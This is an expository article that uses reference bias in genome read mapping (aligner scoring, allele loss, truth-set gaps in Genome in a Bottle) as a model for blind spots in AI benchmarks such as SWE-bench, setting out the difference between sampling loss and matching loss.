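# Reference bias in read mapping as a model for blind spots in AI benchmarks

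## Reads, reference genomes and AI test sets

Reference bias is a systematic error in genome analysis. Laboratories usually work out a person's DNA sequence by comparing short fragments of it with one standard human sequence. Fragments that differ from the standard are more likely to be matched to the wrong place or not matched at all, so the results underrepresent DNA that the standard lacks.

AI developers measure models in a way that looks similar. They use a benchmark, or test set, which is a fixed collection of items with a scoring rule. The items come from sources such as a handful of code repositories, one hospital's scans or a group of writers who share a language. A model may do well on items from those sources and badly on work from elsewhere. A test has a blind spot if it cannot reveal some kind of failure, however many similar items its makers add.

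A single reference genome may hide genetic variants in the same way that test sets drawn from narrow sources hide an AI model's failures. Geneticists have studied what goes wrong when they compare everyone with one sequence, and AI researchers have studied what their test sets contain, but no published work seems to compare the two problems. Any likeness between them is therefore an inference, and a finding about genomes is not in itself evidence about benchmarks.

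### From a blood sample to a list of variants

A human genome has about three billion pairs of bases, the chemical units written A, C, G and T. Sequencing machines read it in pieces, called reads. *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics* (Folland, Monahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the length of the reads from the usual kind of machine as 50 to 300 bases. One experiment yields tens of millions of these reads or more, and none is labelled with the part of the genome it came from.

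*Best practices for germline variant and DNA methylation analysis* (Bonfiglio, Legati and colleagues, 2024) sets out the next steps, which are fairly standard, in order. Each base in a read has a quality score, a logarithmic measure of how likely the machine is to have misread it. A score of 20 means a 1% chance of error, and a score of 30 means a 0.1% chance. Software trims off leftover laboratory sequence and discards poor reads, such as those with more than a tenth of their bases undetermined. These early discards depend on how well the machine worked, and very little on the person's ancestry or any unusual feature of their DNA.

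In mapping, also called alignment, a program compares each read with the reference genome and scores possible positions to find the best fit. It then records the chromosome, the start and end positions, and every mismatch. Another program marks duplicates, which are redundant copies of the same original DNA molecule, so that later steps do not count them twice. Laboratories generally want each position covered by 10 to 30 reads, according to *Detecting human diversity*, a plain-language account from UC Santa Cruz.

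The last step is variant calling, which uses the mapped reads to infer where the person's genome differs from the reference. *Fifteen Years of the Genome Analysis Toolkit as the De Facto Standard* describes how one widely used program does this. The program takes the reads that mapped to a region, assembles the likely local sequences from them, compares both with the reference and infers the genotype, which is the pair of versions the person inherited at that site. Researchers score the resulting list of variants against a truth set, which is a list (or a whole sequence) that the field accepts as correct.

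Geneticists call the versions of a site alleles. The reference allele is the version the reference carries, and any other version is an alternative allele. Neither label means that an allele is normal or faulty, common or rare. Ballouz, Dobin and Gillis (2019), in *Is it time to change the reference genome?*, counted about two million sites at which GRCh37, an earlier edition of the human reference, carries the less common allele. At those sites, most copies of the human genome differ from the reference.

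Reference bias is the tendency to lose, misplace or miscount reads that carry alternative alleles. Suppose the reference has a C at some position, and a person has inherited C from one parent and T from the other. Thirty reads cover the position, and about fifteen of them carry the T. If several of those fifteen fit the reference too poorly to map, because of the T and perhaps other differences nearby, the variant caller receives a count skewed towards C. In a bad case, it reports that the person inherited C from both parents, although the reads that show the T are still in the raw data file.

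### One donor's seventy percent

The human reference genome in general use is GRCh38. The Genome Reference Consortium, the international group that maintains it, released it in 2013 and last patched it in 2022. Genomics needs a common reference because positions mean nothing without one. Ballouz and colleagues place the cancer gene *TP53* at bases 7,666,487 to 7,689,465 of chromosome 17, but those numbers hold only for this reference. Variant databases and gene descriptions use the same coordinates. Ballouz and colleagues liken the reference to a type specimen, the single preserved individual that fixes what a species name refers to and need not be typical of the species.

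Very few people contributed DNA to the human reference genome. The Human Genome Project, the public effort that ran from 1990 to 2003, worked from clone libraries. To make one, a laboratory cuts a person's DNA into fragments of roughly 100,000 to 200,000 base pairs and puts each into a bacterium. The bacteria copy the fragments as they multiply, so several centres can work on identical material. According to the Genome Reference Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions*, about 93% of GRCh38's main sequence comes from 11 libraries, including 70% from a single library, RP11. More than 50 other libraries supply the remaining 7%.

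Sources agree on the 70% figure, though RP11's share was just over 74% in the draft that the project published in 2001. They disagree about how many people supplied the rest. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*, a fact sheet from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, gives 19 other people, mostly of European ancestry. Folland and colleagues say more than 20 people in all, and UC Santa Cruz says more than 50 besides the main donor. Counting donors is hard partly because one person can be the source of several libraries. Undark's *Haunting the Human Genome Project* (2024), an investigation based on the project's own correspondence, found that four of the eight largest libraries in the 2001 draft came from the DNA of Pieter de Jong, the scientist who made them. Those four supplied more than 9% of the sequence, so de Jong and the man behind RP11 together account for over four fifths of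 the draft.

The reference is narrow more because it draws on few people than because it draws on any one continent. The RP11 donor is anonymous, but analysis of his DNA suggests mixed African and European ancestry. *The presence and impact of reference bias on population genomic studies* reproduces one estimate of the origin of the reference's segments: 30.0% European, 15.6% African, 5.0% East Asian and 49.4% uncertain.

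According to Undark, the project's leaders planned in 1996 to combine DNA from many donors, chiefly to protect the donors' anonymity and to discourage any of them from claiming rights over the published sequence. Valerie Schneider, who works on the reference at the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, told UC Santa Cruz that using many people also seemed a good way to capture diversity. In March 1997 de Jong, then at the Roswell Park Cancer Institute in Buffalo, New York, advertised in a local newspaper for 20 volunteers. According to the consent form, no donor was expected to supply more than 10% of the final sequence. De Jong drew two of the 20 blood samples at random, one male and one female, and by August his laboratory was sending out RP11, which covered nearly the whole genome in conveniently large fragments.

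A year later the project's leaders were moving towards taking 60% to 90% of the sequence from one library. Francis Collins, who led the project, saw the problem with the consent form and asked colleagues in an email, "how far can we push this?" Roswell Park's ethics board voted unanimously against trying to find the ten male volunteers and ask them again, and RP11 became the main source of the reference sequence.

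The participants still disagree about why. Collins and Eric Green, who later directed NHGRI, say that joining ten people's DNA would have risked errors, since genomes differ in large insertions and deletions that make two people's sequences hard to stitch together. Robert Waterston, who headed one of the main sequencing centres, considers that a minor factor. He and de Jong recall that time was short, because the company Celera had announced in May 1998 that it would sequence a human genome first, and no second library was ready. De Jong's records show that his next library was unfinished that September, which favours their account. Collins's reason is still relevant to reference bias, because the same large differences make one person's reads hard to map to another person's sequence.

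The Consortium has since tried to remove very rare alleles and has added alternative versions of some highly variable regions, though many analyses leave these extra sequences out. A newer reference, T2T-CHM13, from 2022, is the first complete human sequence, but it is still a single genome. A pangenome combines many people's genomes, usually in a network whose paths split where people differ and rejoin where they agree. The first draft human pangenome, from 2023, contains the genomes of 47 people.

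### From code repositories to a headline number

We can follow the making of an AI benchmark in the same way. SWE-bench tests whether a language model can repair real software. It is built from material on GitHub, a website where programmers keep and discuss code. A user reports a bug or requests a feature in an "issue", and a programmer answers with a "pull request", a proposed change to the code.

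To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started by collecting about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular repositories, all written mainly in Python. They preferred popular projects because these tend to be better maintained, with clearer rules for contributors and more thorough tests.

They then kept only pull requests that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files, which suggested that the programmer had written a test for the fix. Next, they ran the code and dropped any pull request that would not install or run, or that did not make at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 items, about one in forty of the pull requests collected.

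For each item, the model receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase as it stood before the repair, and must produce its own change. The scoring program applies that change and runs the tests that the original repair turned from fail to pass, along with others that check whether older functions still work. An item counts as resolved if all these tests pass, and the headline score is the percentage of items resolved. It measures only the model's performance on 2,294 tasks from 12 projects, although people often read it as a measure of how well the model repairs software.

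Later versions changed both the filters and the sources. For SWE-bench Verified, software engineers reviewed the items and removed those with vague issues or with tests so strict that they might reject a sound repair, according to *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026). *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) drew on 29.5 million pull requests from 145,000 repositories and covered 20 programming languages, but its filters left only 32,079 tasks, roughly one for every 900 pull requests. Requiring tests removed a large share of the candidates, and requiring a linked issue cut the pool by nearly a factor of ten. A benchmark can therefore draw on a great many sources and still include only certain kinds of work.

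### Sampling loss and matching loss

Evidence can go missing from a measurement at two points. One is sampling loss, where a failure goes unseen because no case of that kind was ever collected. Suppose a shopkeeper asks everyone who comes in what is wrong with the shop, and the entrance has steep steps. People in wheelchairs never come in, so nobody complains about the steps, and asking twice as many customers will not change that.

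An online form might require a surname of at least two letters. Someone whose surname is O would get an error message. Some people with that surname give up, while others type "Oo" and are recorded under the wrong name. Both outcomes are examples of matching loss, in which a case is collected but then discarded or misread because it does not fit the reference, filter or answer key.

SWE-bench can have both sampling losses and matching losses. Its 12 repositories are all Python projects, so repairs to Java programs were never collected, and any errors a model would have made on them are sampling losses. The 90,000 pull requests collected from the 12 repositories included repairs without tests, which the filter removed. Those repairs are matching losses, as are correct model answers that an over-strict test marks as wrong.

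In genome analysis, reference bias is a matching loss. The reads that carry the T exist, but a program loses or misplaces them when it compares them with a sequence that has a C. Genetics also has sampling losses. Researchers cannot find variants in people whom nobody has sequenced, and choosing which sites to measure by looking at only some groups introduces a distortion called ascertainment bias. Reference bias is a separate fault, though it also stems from narrow sampling, because the project drew on few donors and their DNA became the standard for judging everyone else's. In a benchmark, the sources usually supply only the items, and the filters and answer keys serve as the standard.

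The remedy depends on whether the loss came from matching or sampling. A laboratory that has kept its raw reads can map them again to a better reference and may recover what it missed. A benchmark's makers can go back to the items they threw out or correct a faulty answer key. But if nobody collected a task, new analysis can't reveal failures on it, and someone has to gather the task from the new source. Reference bias is a close model for the blind spots of AI benchmarks if they come mostly from matching loss. If they come mostly from sampling loss, the result is similar but the cause is different.

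## How mapping to one reference loses reads, and how many

An aligner, the program that maps reads, first uses shortcuts to find candidate positions and then scores the read at those positions. Comparing many millions of reads in full with every position in the reference would take too long. An aligner can lose a read because the shortcuts missed its true position or because the read scored too poorly there. It can also put the read in the wrong place because another position scored as well or better.

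### Seeds, penalties and a minimum score

Bowtie 2 is a widely used aligner whose manual lists its default settings, so we can use it as an exact example. The program first takes short pieces, called seeds, from each read. In the default mode, which requires the whole read to align end to end, seeds are 22 bases long, and a new one starts about every 12 bases in a 100-base read. The program looks up each seed in an index of the reference and accepts only exact matches. A match gives a possible position for the read, and the program then aligns the whole read to the reference there.

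A read identical to the reference scores 0, and each difference costs points. A mismatched base costs 6 points if its quality score is 40 or more, which means at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a misreading. It costs less if the machine was less sure. Where the read has extra bases or lacks some, the gap costs 5 points plus 3 for each base in it. The program rejects any placement that scores below a minimum, which depends on the read's length, L:

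minimum score = −0.6 − 0.6 × L

A 100-base read must therefore score at least −60.6 to pass. A read with ten high-quality mismatches scores −60 and passes, but one with eleven scores −66 and fails. An 18-base insertion lowers the score by 5 + (3 × 18) = 59 points, so the read still passes, while a 19-base insertion lowers it by 62 and the read fails.

Two people's genomes differ at roughly one base in a thousand, so few reads have close to eleven mismatches, and the minimum score matters mostly in unusually variable genes and around insertions. The seed requirement is stricter. Four evenly spaced mismatches lower the score by only 24 points, but they cut a 100-base read into matching stretches of 19 or 20 bases, too short to hold a 22-base seed. If Bowtie 2 maps that read on its own, it will miss the right position, even though the read would easily meet the minimum score there. The read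 with the 18-base insertion may also fail in practice, because Bowtie 2 leaves a default margin of 15 bases on each side for gaps when it aligns a whole read, so it may never evaluate the placement that scores −59. Users can choose shorter seeds or a wider margin, but the search then takes longer.

Many stretches of the genome occur more than once, and a read from one of them may fit several positions equally well. Bowtie 2 then picks one at random and reports a mapping quality, Q = −10 log₁₀ p, where p is the estimated probability that the read came from somewhere else. If two positions fit equally well, p is one half and Q is about 3. Variant callers often ignore reads with Q below some cutoff, such as 10 or 20, so a read can be mapped and still not be used.

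A single alternative allele can send a read to the wrong place. Suppose a gene has a near-copy elsewhere in the genome, and over the length of a read the two differ at only one position, where the reference has a C in the gene and a T in the copy. If someone inherited a T in the gene, reads carrying that T will match the copy perfectly and match the gene with a 6-point penalty. The aligner will place those reads in the copy and may assign that placement some confidence.

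### What missing reads do to a call

The person who inherited a C from one parent and a T from the other is heterozygous at that site. If the aligner loses a fraction *l* of the T reads and none of the C reads, the T's expected share of the remaining reads is (1 − *l*) / (2 − *l*). With a 30% loss, ten or eleven of fifteen T reads remain, and their expected share falls from 50% to 0.7/1.7, or about 41%.

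Whether that changes the genotype depends on how many reads there were to begin with. A simple rule that Ros-Freixedes, Battagin and colleagues (2018) used in a study of pig genomes, *Impact of index hopping and bias towards the reference allele*, shows why. They assumed that the machine misreads one base in a hundred. If the animal inherited C from both parents, each C read has a probability of 0.99 and each T read 0.01. If it inherited C from one parent and T from the other, every read has a probability of 0.5. Multiplying the probabilities of all the reads gives the likelihood of each genotype.

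Fifteen C reads and ten T reads are more than a trillion times as likely under the heterozygous genotype as under two Cs. The rule favours two Cs only when two or fewer T reads remain. A laboratory with thirty reads at the site could therefore lose twelve of the fifteen T reads and still make the right call, but a laboratory with one read of each allele will make the wrong call if it loses the T read.

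Even 41% is a problem for studies that depend on the proportion itself. Researchers who want to know whether a person's two copies of a gene are equally active compare the number of RNA reads from each copy. They could mistake a shortfall caused by the aligner for a biological difference.

Long insertions are harder still. Suppose one of a person's two chromosomes carries 300 bases that the reference lacks. A 100-base read from the middle of the insertion has no counterpart at that point in the reference, so it fails to map or lands on a similar sequence elsewhere. A read that straddles the edge matches on one side only. Unrelated DNA agrees by chance at about one base in four, so a read with more than about 13 bases inside the insertion will usually fall below Bowtie 2's minimum score. Nearly all the reads that map there come from the other chromosome, which looks like the reference. The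 variant caller then has almost no evidence of an insertion and may make no call. Specialised programs can sometimes find the insertion from indirect signs, such as pairs of reads that map an unexpected distance apart.

### A simulation that followed every read

Nobody knows for certain where each real read came from, so it is hard to say how a particular read was lost. Lin, Iyer and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Measuring, visualizing, and diagnosing reference bias with biastools* by simulating reads. They started with a list of variants in HG002, a person whose genome several consortia have studied in detail, and wrote those variants into GRCh38 to produce two complete sequences, one for each set of chromosomes. They then simulated realistic sequencing reads from both, with about fifteen reads from each sequence covering every position. Each read was labelled with its true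 origin, so the researchers could compare that with where it mapped.

They mapped these reads with several aligners and measured the share carrying the reference allele at three points: in the simulated reads, among the reads that mapped back to their true site, and after a counting step had assigned each read to one allele or the other. They could tell what had gone wrong from the point at which the share shifted.

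Lin and colleagues use the term "loss" for cases where reads with the alternative allele fail to map or map somewhere else. The allele's share of reads at the site falls during mapping and does not recover. In "flux", reads from other parts of the genome map to the site and distort the count. These reads usually have low mapping quality because they come from repeated sequences that match several positions almost equally well.

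The remaining route, local bias, affects reads that map to roughly the right place. Suppose the reference has the sequence ATTC seven times in a row and a person has it six times. The aligner can place the gap at any of the seven copies and get the same score. If the counting program checks only the position where the variant list puts the missing copy, it may find no gap there and count the read as a reference read.

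This last fault depends heavily on the counting method. Lin and colleagues found 3,228 cases of local bias on chromosome 20 in reads mapped by Bowtie 2 when they simply counted the bases at each listed position. When they recounted the same reads, at the same mapped positions, with a method that searches each read for the allele together with its neighbouring bases, they found 291.

Most sites came through well. With Bowtie 2 and the better counting method, about 95% of the 55,023 heterozygous single-base sites on chromosome 20 were balanced, as were 92% of the 11,270 insertions and deletions. "Balanced" is a fairly loose standard, though. By the study's definition, a site could lose roughly a quarter of its alternative reads and still qualify. Loss was the commonest fault for both kinds of variant, and it was also the one that varied most between aligners:

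| Aligner and reference | Single-base sites with loss | Insertions and deletions with loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bowtie 2, GRCh38 | 2,108 | 628 |
| BWA-MEM, GRCh38 | 2,084 | 799 |
| BWA-MEM, GRCh38, higher clipping penalty | 1,881 | 435 |
| Minimap2, GRCh38 | 2,028 | 726 |
| Giraffe, GRCh38 only | 1,924 | 659 |
| Giraffe, 2.0 million variant sites added | 1,911 | 630 |
| Giraffe, 6.5 million variant sites added | 1,812 | 600 |
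| Giraffe, 13.5 million variant sites added | 1,752 | 571 |

Giraffe can map reads to a pangenome, where known alternative alleles no longer lower the alignment score. Adding 13.5 million variant sites reduced the number of insertions and deletions with loss from 659 to 571 (13%). Changing one number in BWA-MEM's scoring rule, without changing the reference, reduced the number from 799 to 435 (46%).

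That number controls clipping, which means trimming the end off a read when the trimmed read scores better. Clipping can hide an insertion. In Bowtie 2's optional clipping mode, each matching base adds 2 points. Suppose a read contains a 10-base insertion and then 12 more bases that match the reference. Those 12 bases add 24 points, but the gap needed to reach them subtracts 35, so trimming off the insertion and everything after it raises the score by 11 points. The read still maps to the right place, but it no longer shows the insertion.

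BWA-MEM has its own point values and clips a read only if the gain in score exceeds a set amount. Lin and colleagues raised that amount from 5 to 30, which made the program keep more reads whole. For insertions and deletions, the scoring rule mattered more than the added variants did. For single-base variants, the two changes reduced the number of sites with loss by about the same amount, 10% and 9%. The comparison is imperfect because Giraffe and BWA-MEM are different programs and started from different levels of loss. Even so, a laboratory that blamed the reference for all its missing variants would overlook an easy improvement.

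Bias was worse for insertions than for deletions, particularly for long insertions. A read with a deletion consists entirely of bases that the reference also has, while a read with an insertion has fewer bases to match. Lin and colleagues then scanned HG002's real reads for regions with suspicious signs, such as far too many reads or more than two alleles at a site. The flagged regions covered less than 5% of the reference, but 64% of HG002's known insertions over 100 bases and 49% of the long deletions lay in or next to them. The flags are imperfect evidence of bias, because in a test on simulated reads the scan caught about three quarters of the biased sites but also flagged a fifth to a quarter of the balanced ones.

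### Simulated and real reads compared

The variants in the simulated reads all came from a list, so the test did not measure bias from variants missing from that list. The true amount of bias could therefore be larger.

*Reference flow* (Chen, Solomon and colleagues, 2021) measured bias in simulated and real reads. The team simulated reads from chromosome 21 for 25 people, mapped them to GRCh38 and counted the alleles at heterozygous sites. Reads with the reference allele outnumbered the others by about 1.5%. In real reads from one person (NA12878), the excess was 7.2%. The comparison is rough because the simulated figure covers one chromosome and the real one covers a whole genome, but a gap of that size suggests that simulations leave out much of what makes real reads hard to map.

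The 7.2% is an average over about 2.07 million sites, and the bias was uneven across them. At 44,810 sites (2.2%), one allele had at least 80% of the reads, and at 38,735 of those it was the reference allele. To produce an 80% share through loss alone, an aligner would have to lose three quarters of the other allele's reads. More than half of the skewed sites were in regions where geneticists already had low confidence in their calls, though those regions contained only 17% of all sites.

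Chen and colleagues then mapped the same reads to a reference made from the person's own known alleles. If GRCh38's choice of alleles had caused all the skew, almost none should have remained. In fact, 23,290 strongly skewed sites did. Some of these may be due to chance, and others to repeated sequences that confuse an aligner whatever the reference. The researchers also point to variants missing from the person's list, which would explain why the remaining skew still leaned towards the reference allele. On these numbers, the known differences between this person and GRCh38 account for about half of the extreme cases. (Laboratories don't normally have a personal reference for each patient, though Langmead, in *Minimizing reference bias with an imputed personalized reference*, describes a way to infer one from a subsample of the person's reads.)

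### Changing the reference and keeping the reads

A shortage of reads with the alternative allele can have causes other than the reference. For example, sequencing machines handle some sequences worse than others, and alternative alleles might happen to be more common in those. To test the reference's effect directly, Ros-Freixedes and colleagues sequenced 26 pigs and found about 1.7 million single-base variants on chromosome 1. They then made a second version of the pig reference with the alternative allele at each of those sites, and mapped the same reads to both versions.

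The design shows that the reference caused the loss, because the reads, the animals and the aligner stayed the same and only the bases in the reference changed. About 1.3% of reads with the alternative allele failed to align to the original reference, and about 1.3% of reads with the original allele failed to align when the reference carried the alternative allele instead. If the sequencing machine had been responsible, the same allele would have lost reads both times.

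A 1.3% loss would lower the alternative allele's expected share of reads from 50% to about 49.7%, and it had almost no effect on the genotypes. Ros-Freixedes and colleagues made a best-case data set by taking each allele's count from whichever reference favoured it. Genotypes from this data set agreed with those from much deeper sequencing 81.5% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary reference.

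The figure may understate the problem elsewhere in the genome. The researchers counted reads at sites on a commercial genotyping chip, and chip makers tend to choose sites that are easy to measure. The researchers had also found the variants to swap by mapping reads to the original reference, so the experiment left out any variants that could not be detected that way. They swapped only single bases, so they did not test the effect of long insertions.

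The same study found a much larger bias in the variant caller, the Genome Analysis Toolkit. After assembling the likely local sequences, the toolkit by default discards any supported by fewer than two reads, because a lone odd read is usually a machine error. This threshold works well with thirty reads at each site, but these pigs had an average of two.

If a site's only read carries the alternative allele, the program discards the sequence that contains that allele. It then matches the read to the only sequence left, the reference, and counts it as a reference read. At heterozygous sites with a single read, the program reported two copies of the reference allele in 95.1% of cases, when chance alone should have split the results evenly between that error and two copies of the alternative allele.

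Overall, 62.1% of genotypes agreed with those from the chip. When Ros-Freixedes and colleagues counted alleles directly from the mapped reads instead of using the program's counts, agreement rose to 81.1%. The program's discarding rule, meant to prevent false findings, had caused most of the reference bias in these data. Switching it off let in more errors, and the share of variants that deeper sequencing could not confirm rose from 3.1% to 24.1%.

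### Five immune genes and an independent method

The pig experiment measured loss at fairly ordinary sites. The HLA genes, which help the immune system recognise infections, are close to the opposite extreme because they vary more from person to person than any other human genes. In *Mapping Bias Overestimates Reference Allele Frequencies at the HLA Genes*, Brandt, Aguiar and colleagues (2015) checked the results for five of these genes in the 1000 Genomes Project, a widely used public catalogue of human variation.

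For 930 people in the catalogue, another group had already sequenced the key parts of these genes by the Sanger method. This method reads one chosen stretch of DNA at a time, so it doesn't require mapping millions of short reads to the genome. Brandt and colleagues took the Sanger results as correct and compared the catalogue's genotypes with them site by site.

On average, 18.6% of the catalogue's genotypes were wrong, even though the researchers counted a match when the Sanger result left two alleles possible and one matched the catalogue. In most of the errors, the catalogue listed a reference allele where the person had an alternative one. Half of the errors were at only 18.7% of the sites. At the worst site, in the gene *HLA-DQB1*, the catalogue overstated the frequency of the reference allele by 56 percentage points.

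Brandt and colleagues then tested whether mapping could explain the pattern. Alternative alleles often cluster, so a read that carries one may carry several others. If mapping caused the errors, the worst ones should occur at sites where this happens. The researchers examined the 25 bases on either side of each site in three of the genes. Where the catalogue had overstated the frequency of the reference allele, sequences with the alternative allele had an average of 4.4 other differences from the reference, and sequences with the reference allele had 1.9. Where the catalogue had the frequencies about right, the averages were 1.7 and 1.8.

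That gap could determine whether a read maps. Under Bowtie 2's default scoring, a 51-base read can align with five mismatches at high-quality bases but not six. A typical sequence with the alternative allele at one of the bad sites has 5.4 mismatches, counting the site itself, so it is right at the limit. This is only an illustration, because the 1000 Genomes Project used several aligners and read lengths, but it makes mapping a plausible cause.

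Mapping is probably not the whole cause. *HLA-DRB1* had many large errors, but they did not consistently favour either allele, perhaps because the genome contains several similar copies of that gene and reads get mixed up between them. A shortage of reads may also contribute. Wrong genotypes had slightly fewer reads than right ones, an average of 1.75 against 1.95, and Brandt and colleagues reasonably judged the difference too small to explain the errors. But nearly all the sites had few reads, and the pig study shows that software can favour the reference allele when reads are scarce. Comparing the genotypes with Sanger results shows how many are wrong, but can't by itself show how many of the errors come from the aligner and how many from the variant caller.

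Brandt and colleagues published a list of the unreliable sites, which researchers can exclude. They found that these sites tend to be the ones where people differ most. Excluding them therefore makes the estimated frequencies more accurate but leads researchers to underestimate how varied these genes are.

### How much of the genome is affected

Brandt and colleagues describe the HLA genes as a worst case, so 18.6% is weak evidence about the rest of the genome. *Quantifying reference alignment bias in functional genomics analyses* (Tekkey, Garza and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader estimate, covering three kinds of experiment that measure what DNA is doing. RNA-seq measures which genes are active, ATAC-seq finds stretches of DNA open to the cell's machinery, and whole-genome bisulfite sequencing (WGBS) maps chemical marks on the DNA called methylation.

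Researchers took five people whose genomes were already almost fully assembled and mapped each person's reads to that person's own genome and then to GRCh38. They compared the number of reads that landed in matching windows of about 500 bases. A window counted as biased if GRCh38 gave at least 50% more reads than the person's own genome, or at least a third fewer. By that measure, GRCh38 biased the results in 0.2% of the genome for RNA-seq, 1% for ATAC-seq and 3% for WGBS.

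These percentages are low partly because RNA-seq and ATAC-seq cover only a small part of the genome. Among the windows with enough reads to judge, 2.4% were biased for RNA-seq, 3.5% for WGBS and 12% for ATAC-seq. Much of the ATAC-seq bias seems to come from gaps and mistakes in GRCh38. With the complete reference T2T-CHM13, the ATAC-seq figure fell to 3.6%, while the other two barely changed. Tekkey and colleagues caution against comparing results from the two references directly, because the references do not divide into the same windows.

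The estimates also leave out the most extreme cases. The researchers could compare a window only if they found its counterpart in GRCh38. Many insertions have none, so the analysis excluded them. The 0.2%, 1% and 3% figures therefore omit stretches of DNA that the reference lacks altogether, where every read should go missing or map elsewhere.

How much a person's ancestry matters is unclear from these data. Tekkey and colleagues saw a rough link with ancestry in RNA-seq and none in the other two, but five people are too few to settle the question. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, aligners placed reads from people of African ancestry less accurately than reads from other groups. African populations are the most genetically diverse, so this result would be expected if distance from the reference causes these errors.

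### What the three designs could do for a benchmark

Lin and colleagues simulated their reads, so they knew where each one came from and could tell loss from flux and local bias, but the size of their result depends on which variants they simulated. The allele swap by Ros-Freixedes and colleagues shows that the reference itself causes some of the loss, but only for the kind of difference they swapped. In their Sanger comparison, Brandt and colleagues counted actual errors in real people's results but could not assign each one to a cause.

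An AI benchmark's makers could adapt each of the genetic designs. They could write answers they already know to be right or wrong, some in unusual forms, and see which ones the scoring program misgrades. They could keep a model's answers and change only the answer key, as the pig researchers kept the reads and changed the reference. Or they could ask experts to grade the same answers without seeing the key. These adaptations are inferences, and all three would measure only matching loss.

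## A genome benchmark that inherited the bias of its method

Brandt and colleagues could count errors in the HLA genes because another group had already sequenced the same people by a separate method. Laboratories testing a new aligner or variant caller rarely have such a check. They usually sequence the DNA of a well-studied person and compare their list of variants with a published truth set, often one from the Genome in a Bottle consortium. The consortium made these truth sets largely by mapping reads to a reference genome, so they were open to the same bias as the methods that laboratories test with them.

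### How the consortium decided where to score

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosts the consortium, which has characterised the genomes of seven people: a woman known as HG001 or NA12878, and two families of mother, father and son, one of Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry and the other of Han Chinese ancestry. Lin and colleagues used the variants of the Ashkenazi son, HG002, in their simulations.

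Each truth set consists of a list of the person's variants and a list of the regions where the consortium trusts the variant list. Laboratories score their calls only inside those regions, so they are not penalized for missing a variant elsewhere or credited for finding one. Without this restriction, a laboratory would lose points for correctly finding variants that the consortium's list lacked.

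*Benchmarking challenging small variants with linked and long reads* (Wagner, Olson and colleagues, 2022) describes how the consortium drew up version 4.2.1, which covers all seven people. For most of the genome, researchers mapped reads from several sequencing technologies to the reference and called variants with several programs. They then used experts' rules to decide which results to trust at each position, using signs such as how many reads had mapped there with high confidence. They left out regions where every method was likely to make the same error or where the methods disagreed for no visible reason.

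The researchers also excluded some regions because the person's DNA differs from the reference there in large ways. If someone has an extra copy of a gene, there is no agreed way to record which copy a small variant belongs to. For HG002, the researchers excluded 28.7 million bases of GRCh38 for suspected extra copies, another 39.6 million for large insertions and deletions and the sequence around them, and 0.9 million for inversions (stretches that run backwards). Together these make up about a third of the 203 million known bases that the truth set omits from the 22 numbered chromosomes.

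Other groups have made similar choices. According to *Genomic variant benchmark*, the Platinum Genomes truth set leaned towards easily accessible regions because its makers kept only variants that every algorithm had found. *Quartet DNA reference materials and datasets for comprehensively evaluating germline variant calling* describes a truth set limited to regions where short reads map accurately, about 88% of GRCh38.

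### What a score of 0.999 covers

Laboratories usually report their results as an F1 score, which combines recall, the share of true variants that a method finds, and precision, the share of the variants it reports that are true.

F1 = 2 × (recall × precision) / (recall + precision)

The formula pulls the score towards the lower of the two. A method with a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.5 scores 0.67, below the plain average of 0.75.

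*PrecisionFDA Truth Challenge V2* (Olson, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 competition in which three entries tied for first place with an F1 of 0.999. Version 4.2.1 of the benchmark lists about 3.9 million small variants for HG002, so a method with recall and precision of 0.999 would miss about 3,900 of them and report a similar number of false ones.

The score covers only the trusted regions. Hansen, Dwarshuis and colleagues (2026), in *A complete diploid human genome benchmark for personalized genomics*, point out that version 4.2.1 left out both of HG002's sex chromosomes and 12% of his other chromosomes. Wagner and colleagues put the share missing from the other chromosomes at only 8%, probably because they measured against GRCh38, which lacks some of the sequence in HG002's chromosomes. Measuring a truth set's coverage against the reference can make the set look more complete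 than it is.

The consortium's own updates show how much the choice of regions affects the score. Version 4.2.1 replaced version 3.3.2, which relied mainly on short reads and left out most segmental duplications, long stretches that occur more than once in nearly identical form. Wagner and colleagues scored one set of short-read calls against both versions. The number of missed single-base variants rose from 1,960 to 16,615, although the truth set had grown by only about a tenth. On those figures, the method missed less than 0.1% of the variants in the older list and between 4% and 5% of those that the update added. (The estimate is rough because the update also removed some variants.)

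Olson and colleagues found the same pattern when they rescored the winners of a 2016 competition on the wider truth set. The winners' error rates for single-base variants rose as much as tenfold. Justin Zook, who leads the work at NIST, told Bio-IT World (*Truth Challenge v2*, 2020) that those early methods had been well over 99% accurate, adding, "But that was for defined regions of the genome."

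A laboratory analysing a patient's DNA has no list of trusted regions for that patient. In *Finding easy regions for short-read variant calling from pangenome data*, Li (2025) compared short-read calls with a list of variants made from HG002's complete genome. The error rate for single-base variants was about 10% across whole chromosomes, whereas tests inside trusted regions often give less than 0.5%. The 10% is approximate because even the complete genome is less certain in the hardest regions.

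Li's remedy is a list of regions where variants are easy to call in almost anyone. It covers 88.2% of GRCh38 and 96.3% of the disease-causing variants in ClinVar, a public database. The second figure may overstate the list's coverage of all disease-causing variants, because laboratories are more likely to have found and recorded those in regions that are easy to sequence.

### Errors that the truth set shared with the methods

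Leaving a region out only hides errors, but inside the trusted regions a biased truth set can mislabel both correct and incorrect calls. Wagner and colleagues describe an example in version 3.3.2. Researchers had scored a set of calls from long reads, which run to thousands of bases and are easier to place than short ones. They examined by hand 60 of the calls that the truth set marked as false, and found that the truth set was probably wrong about 20 of them.

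Reference bias had caused 12 of those 20 errors. HG002 had inherited a cluster of variants from one parent, and the short reads carrying them had failed to map, so the consortium's list described only the DNA from his other parent. The long-read method lost points for finding the variants, while a short-read method that failed to map the same reads would have agreed with the list and scored well. Version 4.2.1 corrected ten of the 12 errors and excluded the other two from its trusted regions.

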